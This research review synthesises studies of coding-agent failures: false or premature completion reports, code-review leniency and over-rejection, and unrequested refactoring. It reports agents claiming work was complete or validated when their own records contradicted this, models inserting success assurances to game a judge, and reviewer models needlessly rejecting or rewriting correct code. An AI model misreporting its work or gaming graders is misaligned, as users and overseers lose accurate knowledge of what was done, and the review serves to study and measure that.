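Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 real coding-agent sessions from 1,639 repositories, dating from September 2024 to April 2026. A language model searched each session for episodes in which the developer objected to something the agent had done, and a second pass removed those the conversation didn't support. This left 16,118 episodes, and human reviewers judged 93% of a sample to be genuine.

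In 22.6% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, usually by claiming success too soon. This figure is a share of complaints, not of sessions, and it excludes false claims that nobody noticed or reported.

Misreporting made up a growing share of complaints over time, even as complaints of all kinds became rarer per user message. This may reflect a shift towards command-line sessions rather than a decline in agents' honesty. Misreporting accounted for 26.7% of complaints in command-line sessions and 20.4% in code editors, and the command-line sessions came mostly from the later months, so the overall share would have risen even if nothing had changed within either group. The share also rose within each group, but the trend was too weak to rule out chance.

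### What the false claims are about

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, call a report *unfaithful* if it contains a false or unsupported claim about the agent's own actions and results. They started from 1,221 of the misreporting episodes that Tang and colleagues had identified, so the two studies are not independent.

The researchers kept cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted it was wrong or unsupported. An agent may give in to a mistaken user, so they also compared each claim with the session's records. They classified 339 claims and set aside 56 that the records didn't settle. Of the classified claims, 235 (69.3%) overstated what the agent had achieved. The rest misreported an observation, credited work to the wrong file or version, or gave a faulty technical explanation.

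Among the 235 claims, 110 announced that something was complete when a required part was missing. In 71, the agent promised behaviour under a condition that the code didn't handle. In 56, it inferred that a feature worked from an intermediate result, such as a successful build. (Two claims fell into more than one of these groups.)

Every claim in this collection was already known to be a problem, so the 69.3% figure describes what kind of false claims agents make, not how often they make them. To measure how often, Yang and colleagues checked a separate random sample of 435 reports against the agents' records. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.2%) and three or more in 57.

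The 37.2% covers errors of any size, including a wrong count of files. It also comes from SWE-chat, a collection of sessions that developers chose to make public. Tang and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models wrote 94.9% of the labelled responses in that collection, so the figure may be weak evidence about other companies' models.

### Completion claims in a benchmark

In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested five models on a harder kind of job, in which a coding agent builds, extends or tunes another agent. They then compared the coding agents' final reports with what the agents had done and the feedback the agents had received.

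In the building and tuning tasks, 61 runs ended with a report. The agent claimed to have completed the work in 40 of these reports, and its own records contradicted nine of those claims. The records contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure, though such reports also give an auditor less to contradict. Failing the benchmark's hidden tests was not enough by itself for a report to count as contradicted.

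Several of the nine agents vouched for code without running its final version. Another, running the small model Qwen3.6, called its web-research program complete and validated, and said every citation resolved. One round earlier, the grader had given the program 5 out of 100 on both practice cases and reported finding no matching citations.

In the tasks that extended an existing agent, 33 runs delivered a product, and in 13 of them the product reported outcomes to its users that its own logs or files contradicted. The instructions for one of these tasks asked for honest reporting and warned that a false claim would score worse than an honest admission. Even so, a product built for that task described a change as applied exactly once when the record showed that it had never been applied locally.

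### Descriptions of changes that aren't there

The rate is much lower in pull requests. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* flags the descriptions of 406 of 23,247 agent pull requests (1.7%) as highly inconsistent with the code. The study scores each pull request on rough signs, such as whether a description that mentions tests comes with a changed test file. It doesn't run the code or check each claim. Among 600 hand-labelled pull requests, 74% of those the score flagged were misaligned, but it caught only 55% of the misaligned ones.

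Of 432 partly or wholly misaligned pull requests, 45.4% had descriptions that claimed changes the agent had not made. Another 22.0% understated the scope of the change, and 18.8% contained placeholder or generic text.

Copilot opened 234 of the 406 flagged pull requests. These were 8.7% of its pull requests, compared with 0.4% for Devin. Many of them may be abandoned plans. Copilot's commits often contain the line "Initial plan", and the study advises reviewers to look out for empty changes and phrases like "I'm starting to work on it". Maintainers merged only 3.4% of Copilot's flagged pull requests, compared with 59.4% of its others, as one would expect if much of the work had stopped early. Describing planned work that never happened is misleading, but it is different from claiming to have checked the result.

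The rates from these studies measure different things and can't be averaged.

| Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 435 randomly sampled work reports | 37.2% had at least one false or unsupported claim |
| Tang and colleagues | 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected | 22.6% involved misreported work |
| Wang and colleagues | 61 final reports on building or tuning an agent | 14.8% contradicted the agent's records |
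| *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency* | 23,247 pull requests | 1.7% had a description that fitted the code poorly |

### A migration with two passing tests

In one case that Yang and colleagues describe, an agent changing a database went from a real result to an unsupported claim. An *index* is a structure that speeds up searches in a table. A *composite key* identifies each row by several columns together, such as a calendar's number and an event's number. The task required tables to have the same indexes whether the program had newly created, rebuilt or recovered them.

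Two tests that compared indexes passed, and the agent reported "All tasks complete." These invented lines show the fault in miniature:

```python
def upgrade(table):
    if has_composite_key(table):
        return
    rebuild_with_composite_key(table)
    ensure_indexes(table)
```

The function skips any table that already has a composite key, on the assumption that it needs no more work. If an earlier upgrade had stopped after changing a table's key but before adding its indexes, the function would leave that table without them. The two passing tests didn't show what would happen in that case.

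Someone found the early return while rereading the source code before repairing it. The case doesn't include a table observed to be missing its indexes, so it shows that the agent's claim was unsupported, but not that any database was affected. A supported report could have said, "Both index tests pass. I haven't checked tables that already have composite keys."

Agents have made other false claims after their tests passed. In one session, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the main repository instead of the contributor's copy, so the pull request it was supposed to update had not changed. In another, an agent tested a plugin's startup with a simulated version of the program the plugin connects to. The test took 19 milliseconds and the agent said the plugin should start normally, but it hung the next time the user tried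 to start it.

Even a test written for the exact bug can pass without the bug being fixed. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a fault in the web framework Django, where a command to *flush* output (send any waiting text immediately) did nothing. The official test writes some text, gives the flush command, writes more text, and checks that a flush happened at some point. An agent running a small Qwen model made every write trigger a flush, so the test passed. The agent reported a fix, but the flush command itself still did nothing, and the change caused a new error with outputs that can't be flushed.

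Gao ran 118 repair attempts with two small open models, too few to show how common this is. In a separate exercise, two models judged test results from records that were complete in some cases and missing in others. All 122 verdicts they gave were correct, but they misstated facts in 16 of the responses and claimed more than the evidence covered in another 11. This suggests that the difficulty goes beyond reading test results.

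### How far the comparison holds

A maintainer who writes "works for me" after trying one file on one machine can make the same error as an agent that writes "All tasks complete" after running two tests on a few tables. Both see no failure under one set of conditions and assume the problem is solved under all of them.

"Works for me", however, is usually true, and it covers only what the maintainer tried. The mistake is closing the issue on that basis. "All tasks complete" has no such limit. A model that had learned to imitate the maintainer's comment would be more likely to write "both tests pass for me", which would be an improvement.

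A maintainer who closes an issue as "works for me" is responding to someone else's complaint and is often right that the bug is gone, while an agent that claims to have finished is assessing its own change. The agent's closest human counterpart is the pull request author who writes "Fixes #212. All tests pass." without having run any tests. If agents copied premature claims from people, pull request descriptions and commit messages are likelier sources than closed bug reports.

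It is unclear how often people make such false claims. None of the four studies of agents' claims has a human comparison group, so they provide no human rate to compare with. The 17% for non-reproducible bugs can't serve as a human baseline, because it counts closures that were mostly reasonable, while the 37.2% counts reports containing an error.

### What could reach a model in training

Filtering further weakens the case that models learned premature claims of completion from bug closures. The human studies used Bugzilla and a similar tracker, Jira, while the issue threads in StarCoder2's corpus come from GitHub. Bugzilla pages could still reach a model through general web text. StarCoder2's corpus can include "works for me" closures from GitHub, but Clean-PR, another GitHub corpus, usually lacks them.

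A corpus like Clean-PR could teach overconfidence in another way, because nearly every bug report in it comes with an accepted change. A model trained on this text could learn that editing the relevant file usually fixes the bug. That may be true of changes that passed human review, but no one has reviewed the model's own first attempts. Testing this hypothesis would require training on rejected changes as well.

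Agentic traces are a more direct route because they end with completion reports. If one in ten of the million or more runs in NVIDIA's blend ended with an overstated claim, the model would be trained on about 100,000 such claims. Keeping only runs with passing tests wouldn't solve this, since the migration agent's tests passed too.

### Rewards for passing tests and for confidence

Tang and colleagues suggest a different cause. Training may reward correct code and confident, finished-sounding answers because honest reporting is harder to measure. These are two effects, and each needs its own evidence.

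As with commit messages, a reward based only on tests can't directly favour a confident report over a careful one. But it can teach the agent to stop working once the visible tests pass, which may leave much of the work undone. In *AgentSWE*, 11 of the runs that built an agent from scratch ended with a score of at least 90 on the practice cases, but those agents averaged 9.9 on hidden ones.

The wording matters once a person or a model grades the report. Suppose the work is complete with probability $c$. A grader adds $b$ to the score for a confident report and subtracts $k$ for a false one, but catches only a fraction $d$ of false claims. Compared with a cautious report, the confident one gains on average

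$$b - (1-c)\,d\,k.$$

With $c = 0.7$, $b = 0.1$ and $k = 1$, a grader that catches one false claim in ten leaves a gain of 0.07, so training would favour confidence. If the grader catches six in ten, the gain becomes a loss of 0.08.

Better checking seems feasible. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a report and the session's records and asked for any unfaithful claims, it found 60% of them, and 87% when it also had the researchers' categories of false claims as a guide. A grader that sees only the final report would have much less evidence to check the claims against.

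There is some evidence that models learn to exploit such graders. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model trained to simulate an agent's tools began to insert assurances of success into its predicted tool results. This raised its scores from a judge without making the predictions more accurate. They also cite SALMON, an earlier training method, whose assistant added claims that its own answers were helpful or perfect. But they mention a counterexample, in which persuasive answers with no information about the task won less than 1% of comparisons. Confidence may therefore help mainly when real work backs it, as in the migration case.

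These examples show that rewards can produce false assurances, but they don't show that this happened in Claude Code or Codex. Yang and colleagues describe the reward explanation as a hypothesis for future work to test. Some of the behaviour also varies by model. In one of Gao's tasks, both small models made edits that crashed the test program before the tests could start. Devstral reported a fix in one such attempt, while Qwen ended three such attempts without claiming success.

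None of these studies compares a model trained on threads with "works for me" closures to one trained without them, so none measures a link between the closures and agents' claims. An experiment could vary only those closures in training and then audit the two models' reports on the same tasks. Yang and colleagues propose a different experiment, in which an agent receives feedback on each false claim during training. They warn that penalising false claims alone could teach an agent to say less about what it had achieved, so the feedback would also have to preserve the accurate parts of a report. Even if such training worked, it wouldn't show where the habit came from, because feedback can suppress a habit whether the model learned it from people or from earlier rewards.

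## Code review: approvals without comment, lenient reviewers and pushback

A false "All tasks complete" does less harm if a careful reviewer reads the change before anyone merges it. Human reviewers aren't always careful, and many approvals in the public record contain only "looks good to me" or no comment at all. A model that learned to review from this record might approve too easily. It might also object too readily, because reviewers write most when they object.

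### How often people approve without comment

Three numbers for superficial human review circulate in the research: 64.7%, 18% and 14%. Each measures something different.

*Towards unmasking LGTM smells in code reviews* (2024) examined pull requests from five large software projects. Reviewers left no comments on 64.7% of them. The researchers used missing comments as a rough sign of superficial review, which is hard to detect automatically. When they read reviews by hand, they found superficial ones 3.5 times as often among those without comments. Developers also added more commits after approval to pull requests without comments. But the linked issues were not reopened significantly more often, so the study doesn't show that silent approvals let more bugs through.

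Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, write that 18% of pull requests have an LGTM approval. They cite the 2024 study and Doğan and Tüzün (2022), *Towards a taxonomy of code review smells*. Doğan and Tüzün can't be the source, because they decided not to measure LGTM approvals. If 18% is the overall rate of superficial reviews in the 2024 study, the ratio of 3.5 implies a rate of about 24% for reviews without comments and 7% for the rest, so about three in four reviews without comments would have been adequate.

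The 14% comes from *Anti-patterns in Modern Code Review* (2021), in which Chouchen, Ouni and colleagues read 100 code reviews from the cloud-computing project OpenStack and judged 14 to be shallow. With such a small sample, the true rate could be from about 9% to 22%. They counted a review as shallow if a complex change received no comments on specific lines, but also if the comments were vague or dealt only with trivia such as variable names. A review with ten remarks about spacing would therefore count as shallow, even though it was not a quick approval.

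### What a silent approval can mean

Doğan and Tüzün gave up on measuring LGTM approvals because of feedback from the developers they surveyed. One explained that a reviewer sometimes finds nothing wrong and approves at once, which the proposed definition would have counted as bad practice. In the calendar example, a silent approval would leave the same record whether the reviewer had tried the fix on twenty files or never opened it.

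An approval without comment may also come at the end of a long discussion. Graphite, which sells code-review software, reports on its own data in *prs merged after minimal review*. In 16% of merged pull requests, a reviewer approved without comment, but the thread also contained comments or requests for changes, which the author had perhaps already addressed. In another 19%, all the reviews together came to fewer than three words, and "LGTM" was among the most common.

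Doğan and Tüzün examined 226,292 merged changes from eight open-source projects and found that in about 35% of cases nobody but the author had reviewed the change. The share was 4% for Qt, whose guidelines tell developers not to approve their own changes, and 60% for LibreOffice. As with commit messages, the habit varies widely between projects, so a model's exposure to unreviewed changes depends on which projects are in its training data.

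### Why review datasets leave out approvals

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design of datasets for training models to write review comments. Each example pairs one code change with one human comment or one revised version of the code. Researchers then score the model on how closely its output resembles the human text.

A dataset that pairs code changes with review comments leaves out every change that was approved without comment. Suppose a project has 1,000 reviewed changes, 647 of them without comments. Approval without comment is the most common response in the full record, but the paired dataset keeps only the other 353 changes, so a model that fits it perfectly will comment on every change it sees. If models imitate the most frequent response in their training data, the same human behaviour would therefore produce opposite habits depending on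 how researchers prepared the data.

A corpus of whole pull requests, such as Clean-PR, can keep those that were approved without comment, and these examples presumably end after the code edits. If a model is also trained on data in which reviewers always comment, the wording of a later request for a review could determine which pattern it follows.

*Too Noisy To Learn* (2025) reports that paired datasets also contain a significant number of comments that are vague or give the author nothing to act on, even after cleaning with simple rules and machine learning. The researchers warn that training on these comments may lead models to write poor ones. This is plausible, since removing noisy messages helped Tao and colleagues' commit-message model. Recognising poor comments requires understanding both the comment and the code, so the researchers propose using a large language model to filter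 them out.

Cleaning the data doesn't restore the missing approvals, and a filter for useful comments would probably remove the few written ones too, because "LGTM" gives the author nothing to act on. The model might then write better objections but have even fewer examples of reviewers finding nothing wrong.

### What an approval rate doesn't show

A reviewer can make two kinds of mistake. A *false acceptance* approves a defective change, and a *false rejection* turns down a good one.

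Suppose 1,000 changes arrive and 10% of them are defective. A lenient reviewer approves 95% of the good changes and 60% of the defective ones, or 855 and 60. The share of defective changes among those approved is

$$\frac{60}{855 + 60} = 6.6\%.$$

Reviewing 1,000 changes lowered the share of defects only modestly, from 10% to 6.6%. The reviewer also rejected 85 changes, 45 of which were good, so a reviewer can be too lenient and too critical at the same time.

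The result also depends on how many of the incoming changes are defective. If only 2% were, the same reviewer would approve 931 good changes and 12 defective ones, so 1.3% of the approved changes would have a defect. A team that looked only at its approved changes might credit the reviewer for a low defect rate that was due to careful authors.

### False rejections of short programs

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, measured how often models approve buggy code and reject correct code. They took more than 700 short programming tasks from three public benchmarks and prepared a correct and a buggy program for each. Five models read the task description and one program, then judged whether the program met the description without running tests. The shortest prompt asked only for a yes or no. A second also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for an explanation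 and a corrected program if the answer was no.

The table compares the shortest and longest prompts on one of the benchmarks, HumanEval.

| Model | Correct programs rejected, shortest prompt | Correct programs rejected, longest prompt | Buggy programs accepted, shortest prompt | Buggy programs accepted, longest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
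| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.1% |

These models are strict reviewers. If 100 of 1,000 programs were buggy, GPT-4o with the shortest prompt would accept only two or three of the buggy ones but reject 236 good ones, so about 70% of its rejections would be mistaken. With the longest prompt, 87% of its rejections would be mistaken.

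The models accepted more bugs on another benchmark, QuixBugs, which consists of small classic algorithms. With the shortest prompt, Mistral accepted 40% of the buggy programs there and rejected 40% of the correct ones.

The longest prompt asks for the verdict before the explanation, so writing the explanation can't have caused the rejections. The request itself must have made the difference. It asks for more work only if the answer is no, which may suggest that a fault is expected. It also resembles the many human documents in which someone quotes faulty code and then repairs it, so contextual imitation is a possible cause. The same trained model went from rejecting a quarter of correct programs to three quarters when the prompt changed, so its training data alone can't explain the increase.

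Jin and Chen also sorted the reasons given in 4,190 false rejections. In 48%, the reason was an alleged error in the program's logic, often without an example of an input that would trigger it. Another 14% relied on a requirement that the description didn't contain. Complaints about style were rare, whereas about 75% of comments in human review concern maintainability, such as naming and structure, according to older studies that Yang and colleagues cite. This difference is weak evidence against imitation of human reviewers, because Jin and Chen asked the model whether the code met its requirements, which discourages remarks about naming.

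### Rewriting code that already works

Newer models make the same kind of mistake less often. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, running in Codex, write solutions to 116 competitive programming problems. Each model then reviewed its own drafts and the other's without running them, and returned a final program.

| Writer | Reviewer | Failing drafts fixed | Working drafts broken |
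|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 |
| Claude | Codex | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 |
| Codex | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 |
| Codex | Codex | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 |

Codex's review lowered the share of Claude's programs that passed from 91.4% to 82.8%, while Claude's review raised the share for Codex from 71.6% to 89.7%. Much of this difference comes from the drafts they reviewed. Claude's drafts included only 10 failing programs to fix and 106 working ones to break, so even a fairly good reviewer could do net harm. Still, on Claude's drafts the two reviewers fixed the same number of programs and Codex broke ten more, so Codex does seem to have been the more destructive reviewer.

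In one case, Codex replaced a working solution based on a sorted list with one that used a different data structure, and the new program failed. Xiang and colleagues read a sample of such cases and concluded that Codex tends to start over when it is uncertain, while Claude tends to repair one detail. They didn't count the rewrites, so this is only their impression.

The prompt encouraged the reviewer to change the draft. The instructions were to look for bugs and inefficiencies and then write out a complete program, either the original or an improved version, with no separate step for deciding whether the draft needed any change. Xiang and colleagues suggest adding that step, which would also test how much of the damage comes from the prompt.

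The highest rate of broken drafts, 12%, is well below the rates at which Jin and Chen's models rejected correct programs, but the two aren't directly comparable. The 12% excludes needless rewrites that still passed the tests, while the earlier study counted every needless rejection. The true rate of unnecessary intervention is therefore probably higher.

### Missed defects in real pull requests

When models review real pull requests, their main problem is overlooking defects. Pereira and colleagues traced known bugs in Python projects back to the pull requests that introduced them, then gave 174 of these pull requests to nine AI reviewers. The best two, based on GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini, found about a third of the known defects. Both critiqued and revised their own reviews before submitting them.

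Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google, found only 8.1%, although the language models that judged the reviews rated 78% of its comments useful. An author who received several sensible suggestions from it might reasonably assume the rest of the code was fine.

This benchmark is hard for any reviewer because each pull request was merged with its bug, so any human reviewers had missed the bug or let it pass. Since every pull request contains a known defect, the benchmark can't measure how often a reviewer would reject a good change. A reviewer that misses the known bug hasn't necessarily approved the change, because it may have objected to something else.

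Yang and colleagues studied reviews of instruction files for agents, such as AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md. They collected 1,912 concerns that human reviewers had raised about these files and had three agents review the same pull requests. OpenCode raised 3.9% of the concerns, Claude Code 3.2% and Codex 1.3%. The scoring did not count valid concerns that the humans had missed. These files are also harder to check than code, since no test can show that a rule is unnecessary. For ordinary code, Yang and colleagues cite a benchmark in which individual tools matched 20% to 32% of the human concerns.

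Nearly a third of Codex's reviews in this experiment were under 600 characters, and Yang and colleagues describe them as single-sentence dismissals that never engaged with the instructions. These reviews are the closest AI equivalent in these studies to a human reviewer's quick approval.

On GitHub, people and AI reviewers write different kinds of empty reviews. Of the human comments on instruction files, 18.9% were rubber-stamp approvals, while 39.5% of the AI comments were file-by-file summaries that didn't judge the change. If AI reviewers had just learned to imitate careless people, they would write "LGTM", so the summaries more likely come from a product's template or from post-training that favours thorough-looking answers. Yang and colleagues didn't test either explanation.

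### Leniency as a company setting

Some AI reviewers can approve a change without human involvement, and the company that runs them decides how lenient they are. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, a system Meta introduced because its developers, helped by AI, were producing changes faster than people could review them.

RADAR first uses a separate model to estimate how likely a change is to cause a serious failure. A policy then sets the cut-off. By default, only the safest 5% of changes by human authors qualify. For the company's AI refactoring tool, the safest 20% qualify, or the safest 50% if the type of task has a good safety record. A language model then reads the code and can approve the change only if its confidence is at least 8 out of 10, everything in the change belongs to a safe category such as removing unused code, and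 it finds no sign of risk.

When Meta moved a cut-off from the safest 25% to the safest 50%, RADAR's approval rate reached 60.31%. The rate reflects Meta's tolerance for risk at least as much as the language model's habits, because Meta could lower it by moving the cut-off back, without retraining anything.

RADAR-reviewed changes had one-third the reversal rate of other changes and one-fiftieth the rate of production incidents. But RADAR selects changes it expects to be safe, so even a reviewer that approved nearly everything could achieve good results, as in the example with 2% defects. To measure what the language model adds, Meta would have to compare changes with the same risk score, with and without the model's review.

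### Giving way to the author

A reviewer who finds a real problem must also stand by the objection when the author disagrees. Chouchen and colleagues reproduce an OpenStack review in which one reviewer did this but another didn't. The author proposed replacing a software component, saying that the old version was deprecated (its developers planned to retire it). One reviewer found no evidence of this and asked for a link. A week later, a second reviewer approved the change with the comment "This makes sense."

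The first reviewer asked again. The author admitted that he had perhaps read too much into the source code, but argued that the change was good practice anyway. The reviewer disagreed and formally voted against it, and the author withdrew the change. A model could learn from this thread either to accept a plausible description or to ask for evidence.

Disagreements of this kind aren't rare, since reviewers reached conflicting verdicts in 20 of the 100 reviews that Chouchen and colleagues examined. Only five of the 100 were hostile, which is a separate habit. A corpus of accepted pull requests would leave out the OpenStack thread, because the author abandoned the change. Filtering for acceptance therefore removes some of the best examples of reviewers who were right to hold firm, along with cases where reviewers were stubborn and wrong.

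People also defer to AI reviewers. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports an experiment in which human reviewers who started from a ChatGPT review kept 89% of the issues it had raised and mostly commented on the parts of the code it had flagged. They may have kept the issues because the issues were valid, but the review clearly influenced where they looked. If reviews written this way enter a training corpus, the human comments will partly reflect what an earlier model flagged.

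The evidence on AI reviewers consists of a few cases. Yang and colleagues found that an agent can load the instruction file under review as its own instructions, and that in several cases it obeyed the rules it was supposed to assess. In another case, OpenCode praised a file's description of the project's folders, even though it listed one that didn't exist. Codex made the opposite mistake on a different pull request, where it recommended reversing the author's decisions to support only Python 3.12 and to leave out graphics processors for the time being.

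None of these cases shows an AI reviewer dropping a correct objection because the author argued with it. Testing for that would require at least two rounds of review, with the author replying in between, sometimes with a sound rebuttal and sometimes with a confident but false one. A good reviewer would give way only to the sound rebuttals. The test would need both kinds of reply because a reviewer that always gave way, or never did, would still do well on one kind.

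### Too lenient or too critical?

There is stronger evidence that AI reviewers object too much, but mainly when they review short, self-contained programs that they can't run. The problem gets worse when the prompt asks for explanations and fixes, and newer models still rewrite code needlessly. Many of the objections are likely to be wrong, so a developer who uses a model to review such programs should run the original code before accepting a replacement.

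In large pull requests and instruction files, AI reviewers overlook most of the problems that researchers know about. A team that treated a lack of comments as approval would let many defects through. The effect is lenient, but the cause seems to be mostly a failure to notice problems. A lenient habit would mean approving a change despite a visible problem, or without looking properly. Codex's single-sentence reviews may be an example of not looking properly, but they come from one product reviewing one unusual kind of file.

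Neither pattern can yet be traced to human reviews. Paired datasets could teach a model to find fault with everything, but no one has shown that the models in these studies learned to review from such data. Changing only the prompt also nearly tripled GPT-4o's false rejections. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same human reviews, but with the silent approvals removed for the second copy. If the second copy rejected more good changes without catching more defects, the missing approvals would be a cause of excess objection.

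## Tangled commits and unrequested changes

A reviewer can miss a defect more easily when the change that contains it also does other things. In this diff, a developer fixes the missing end time in a function that describes a calendar event, but also renames a variable and reformats the code:

```diff
-def describe(ev):
-    return {'title': ev.title,
-            'ends': ev.end}
+def describe(event):
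+    return {
+        "title": event.title,
+        "ends": event.end or event.start + timedelta(hours=1),
+    }
```

The fix alone would change one line. With the new name, quotes and layout, the commit deletes three lines and adds five, and reformatting the rest of the file could add hundreds more changed lines. Renaming a variable is a *refactoring*, a change to the structure of code that should leave its behaviour the same. This renaming may change behaviour, because any code that calls `describe(ev=meeting)` will now fail.

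### Why developers mix changes

In *The Impact of Tangled Code Changes* (2013), Herzig and Zeller describe a developer who works on a bug fix, a feature and a clean-up, then commits everything together. They consider this natural. For example, if a misleading method name caused a bug, they would count renaming the method as part of the fix.

Tangled commits make other people's work harder. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites a controlled study by Tao and Kim in which reviewers answered questions about a tangled change more accurately when they saw its parts separately. A tangled fix is also harder to undo, since reverting it removes the unrelated work too.

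Tangling misleads researchers who treat every line in a bug-fixing commit as part of the fix. In the diff above, they would conclude that the title line had a bug. When Herzig and Zeller separated tangled changes with an algorithm, the bug count changed for an average of 16.6% of source files. A model trained on such commits has a similar problem, because nothing in the diff marks which lines were needed to fix the bug.

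### How often people do it

Herzig and Zeller examined 3,047 bug-fixing commits from five Java projects. They classified 298 as tangled and 251 as single-purpose, but couldn't decide about the other 2,498. The share they could confirm as tangled ranged from 7% to 20% by project. These are lower bounds because any of the undecided commits could also be tangled, so the true overall rate could be anywhere from 10% to 92%.

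In *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits* (2020), Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues had four people label each of 289,904 changed lines in 3,498 bug-fixing commits, and accepted a label if at least three agreed. Of these lines, 25.1% fixed the bug, 39.6% changed tests and 14.0% changed documentation. Adding a test with a fix is good practice, so the low share of lines that fixed the bug isn't evidence of a bad habit.

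In production code, which excludes tests and examples, 49.2% of the lines fixed the bug. Almost half of the commits changed white space in this code, but only 7.8% contained a refactoring and 2.9% an unrelated improvement. The labellers failed to agree on 14.3% of production lines, mostly over whether a line belonged to the fix. Depending on how those lines are counted, between 12% and 35% of the bugs had a fix mixed with refactoring or unrelated improvements.

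### People and agents on the same issues

In *Refactoring Runaway*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared human and agent patches for 128 Java issues from the Multi-SWE-bench benchmark. Each issue had one human fix, and the agents' patches came from three harnesses, each running the same 12 older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. None of the issues was mainly a request for refactoring, so the researchers counted as tangled every refactoring that a detection program found.

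| | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Patches | 128 | 3,691 |
| Patches with a refactoring | 47 (36.72%) | 791 (21.43%) |
| Refactorings found | 224 | 2,429 |
| Average per patch | 1.75 | 0.66 |
| Distinct types | 46 | 73 |

The human rate comes from only 128 patches, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 45%. The agents' rate is below that range.

Relative to the number of refactorings they made, people used more types of refactoring than agents did. Tian and colleagues also conclude that agents refactor in more varied ways, but a larger sample naturally turns up more types. People used 46 types in 224 refactorings. Agents used 35 types in 454 refactorings with the Agentless harness, 36 in 272 with OpenHands, and all 73 in 1,703 with SWE-agent.

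When refactoring, people most often moved code into its own method, while agents most often gave a name to part of an expression.

Some issues seem to call for refactoring. When the human fix included refactoring, 30% of the agents' patches did too, compared with 17% when it didn't. But about half of the agents' patches that included refactoring were for issues a person had fixed without it.

Some of the agents' "refactorings" were accidents. In the Gson library, GPT-4o running in SWE-agent pasted an unrelated test class over the top of a file, which the detection program counted as moving a class. Two other patches rolled a whole project back to an older version, which the program counted as 1,122 refactorings. The researchers excluded those two patches but not the Gson one, so the rate of deliberate refactoring is somewhat below 21.43%. The accidents may also have inflated the number of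 refactoring types.

### What the 50% to 71% refers to

*Refactoring Runaway* states in its introduction that 50.44% to 71.28% of agent-generated patches contain an unnecessary or unsafe refactoring. These must be percentages of the patches that contain refactoring, since only 21.43% of all the patches do.

Tian and colleagues had two language models judge those patches. Gemini 2.5 Pro found a problem in 399 of 791, and DeepSeek-V3.2 in 561 of the 787 it could process. Those counts are about 11% and 15% of all 3,691 patches.

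The label also covers refactorings that the fix needed but the agent carried out badly, and one such case is enough for a patch to count. No large-scale human check confirmed the judgements, and the models didn't assess the human patches, so nobody knows whether people's refactorings were necessary more often than the agent's.

### Broken builds and a repair method

Agent patches with refactorings were less likely to compile. Tian and colleagues estimate an odds ratio of 0.42, after controlling for the task, the model, the harness and the size of the patch. If a patch without refactorings had a 50% chance of compiling, a similar patch with refactorings would have about a 30% chance. Refactoring had no clear association with whether the patch resolved the issue.

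Changes to methods had the worst results, with odds ratios of 0.23 for compiling and 0.22 for resolving the issue. In one task on the Jackson library, the correct solution added a new version of a method that takes an extra value. An agent changed the existing method to take the value instead. Other code required the original version, so the program no longer compiled.

That case shows how a refactoring can break a patch, but the odds ratios don't prove that refactoring is generally the cause. An agent that misunderstands the code may both restructure more and make more mistakes.

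The researchers' repair method, RefUntangle, uses a language model to assess whether each refactoring in a patch is necessary and safe. The model then rewrites the patch to keep the refactorings that are both, correct those that are necessary but unsafe, and remove the rest.

| Model used for the repair | Patches | Compiled before | Compiled after | Newly resolved issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 476 | 19.75% | 29.62% | 6 (1.26%) |
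| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 370 | 18.92% | 47.03% | 16 (4.32%) |

On average, the share of patches that compiled rose from 19.34% to 38.33%, and 2.79% of the patches newly resolved their issue. But the researchers compared the rewritten patches only with the originals, so some of the gain may come from giving a capable model a second attempt rather than from the focus on refactoring. They also left out patches that already worked, so the results don't show how often the method would damage a working patch.

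### Newer agents and longer tasks

In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) tested 18 recent models, all in GitHub's Copilot CLI. They divided each successful patch into blocks of adjacent changed lines, undid one block at a time, and reran the task's tests. If the tests still passed, the patch didn't need that block.

On SWE-bench Verified, where most requests are narrow, an average of 88.7% of the code blocks in agents' patches were necessary to pass the tests, compared with 86.4% in developers' patches. The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer, but most of the extra edits were tests or documentation. Both shares of necessary code were lower on DeepSWE, a set of longer, broader tasks that mostly ask for new features, at 79.7% for agents and 78.5% for developers.

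However, this method misses many tangled changes. All the changed lines in the calendar diff are adjacent, so they form one block. Undoing that block would bring back the bug, so the method would count the new name and quotes as needed. If a renaming spans several blocks, undoing one of them usually breaks the program, so each block seems necessary.

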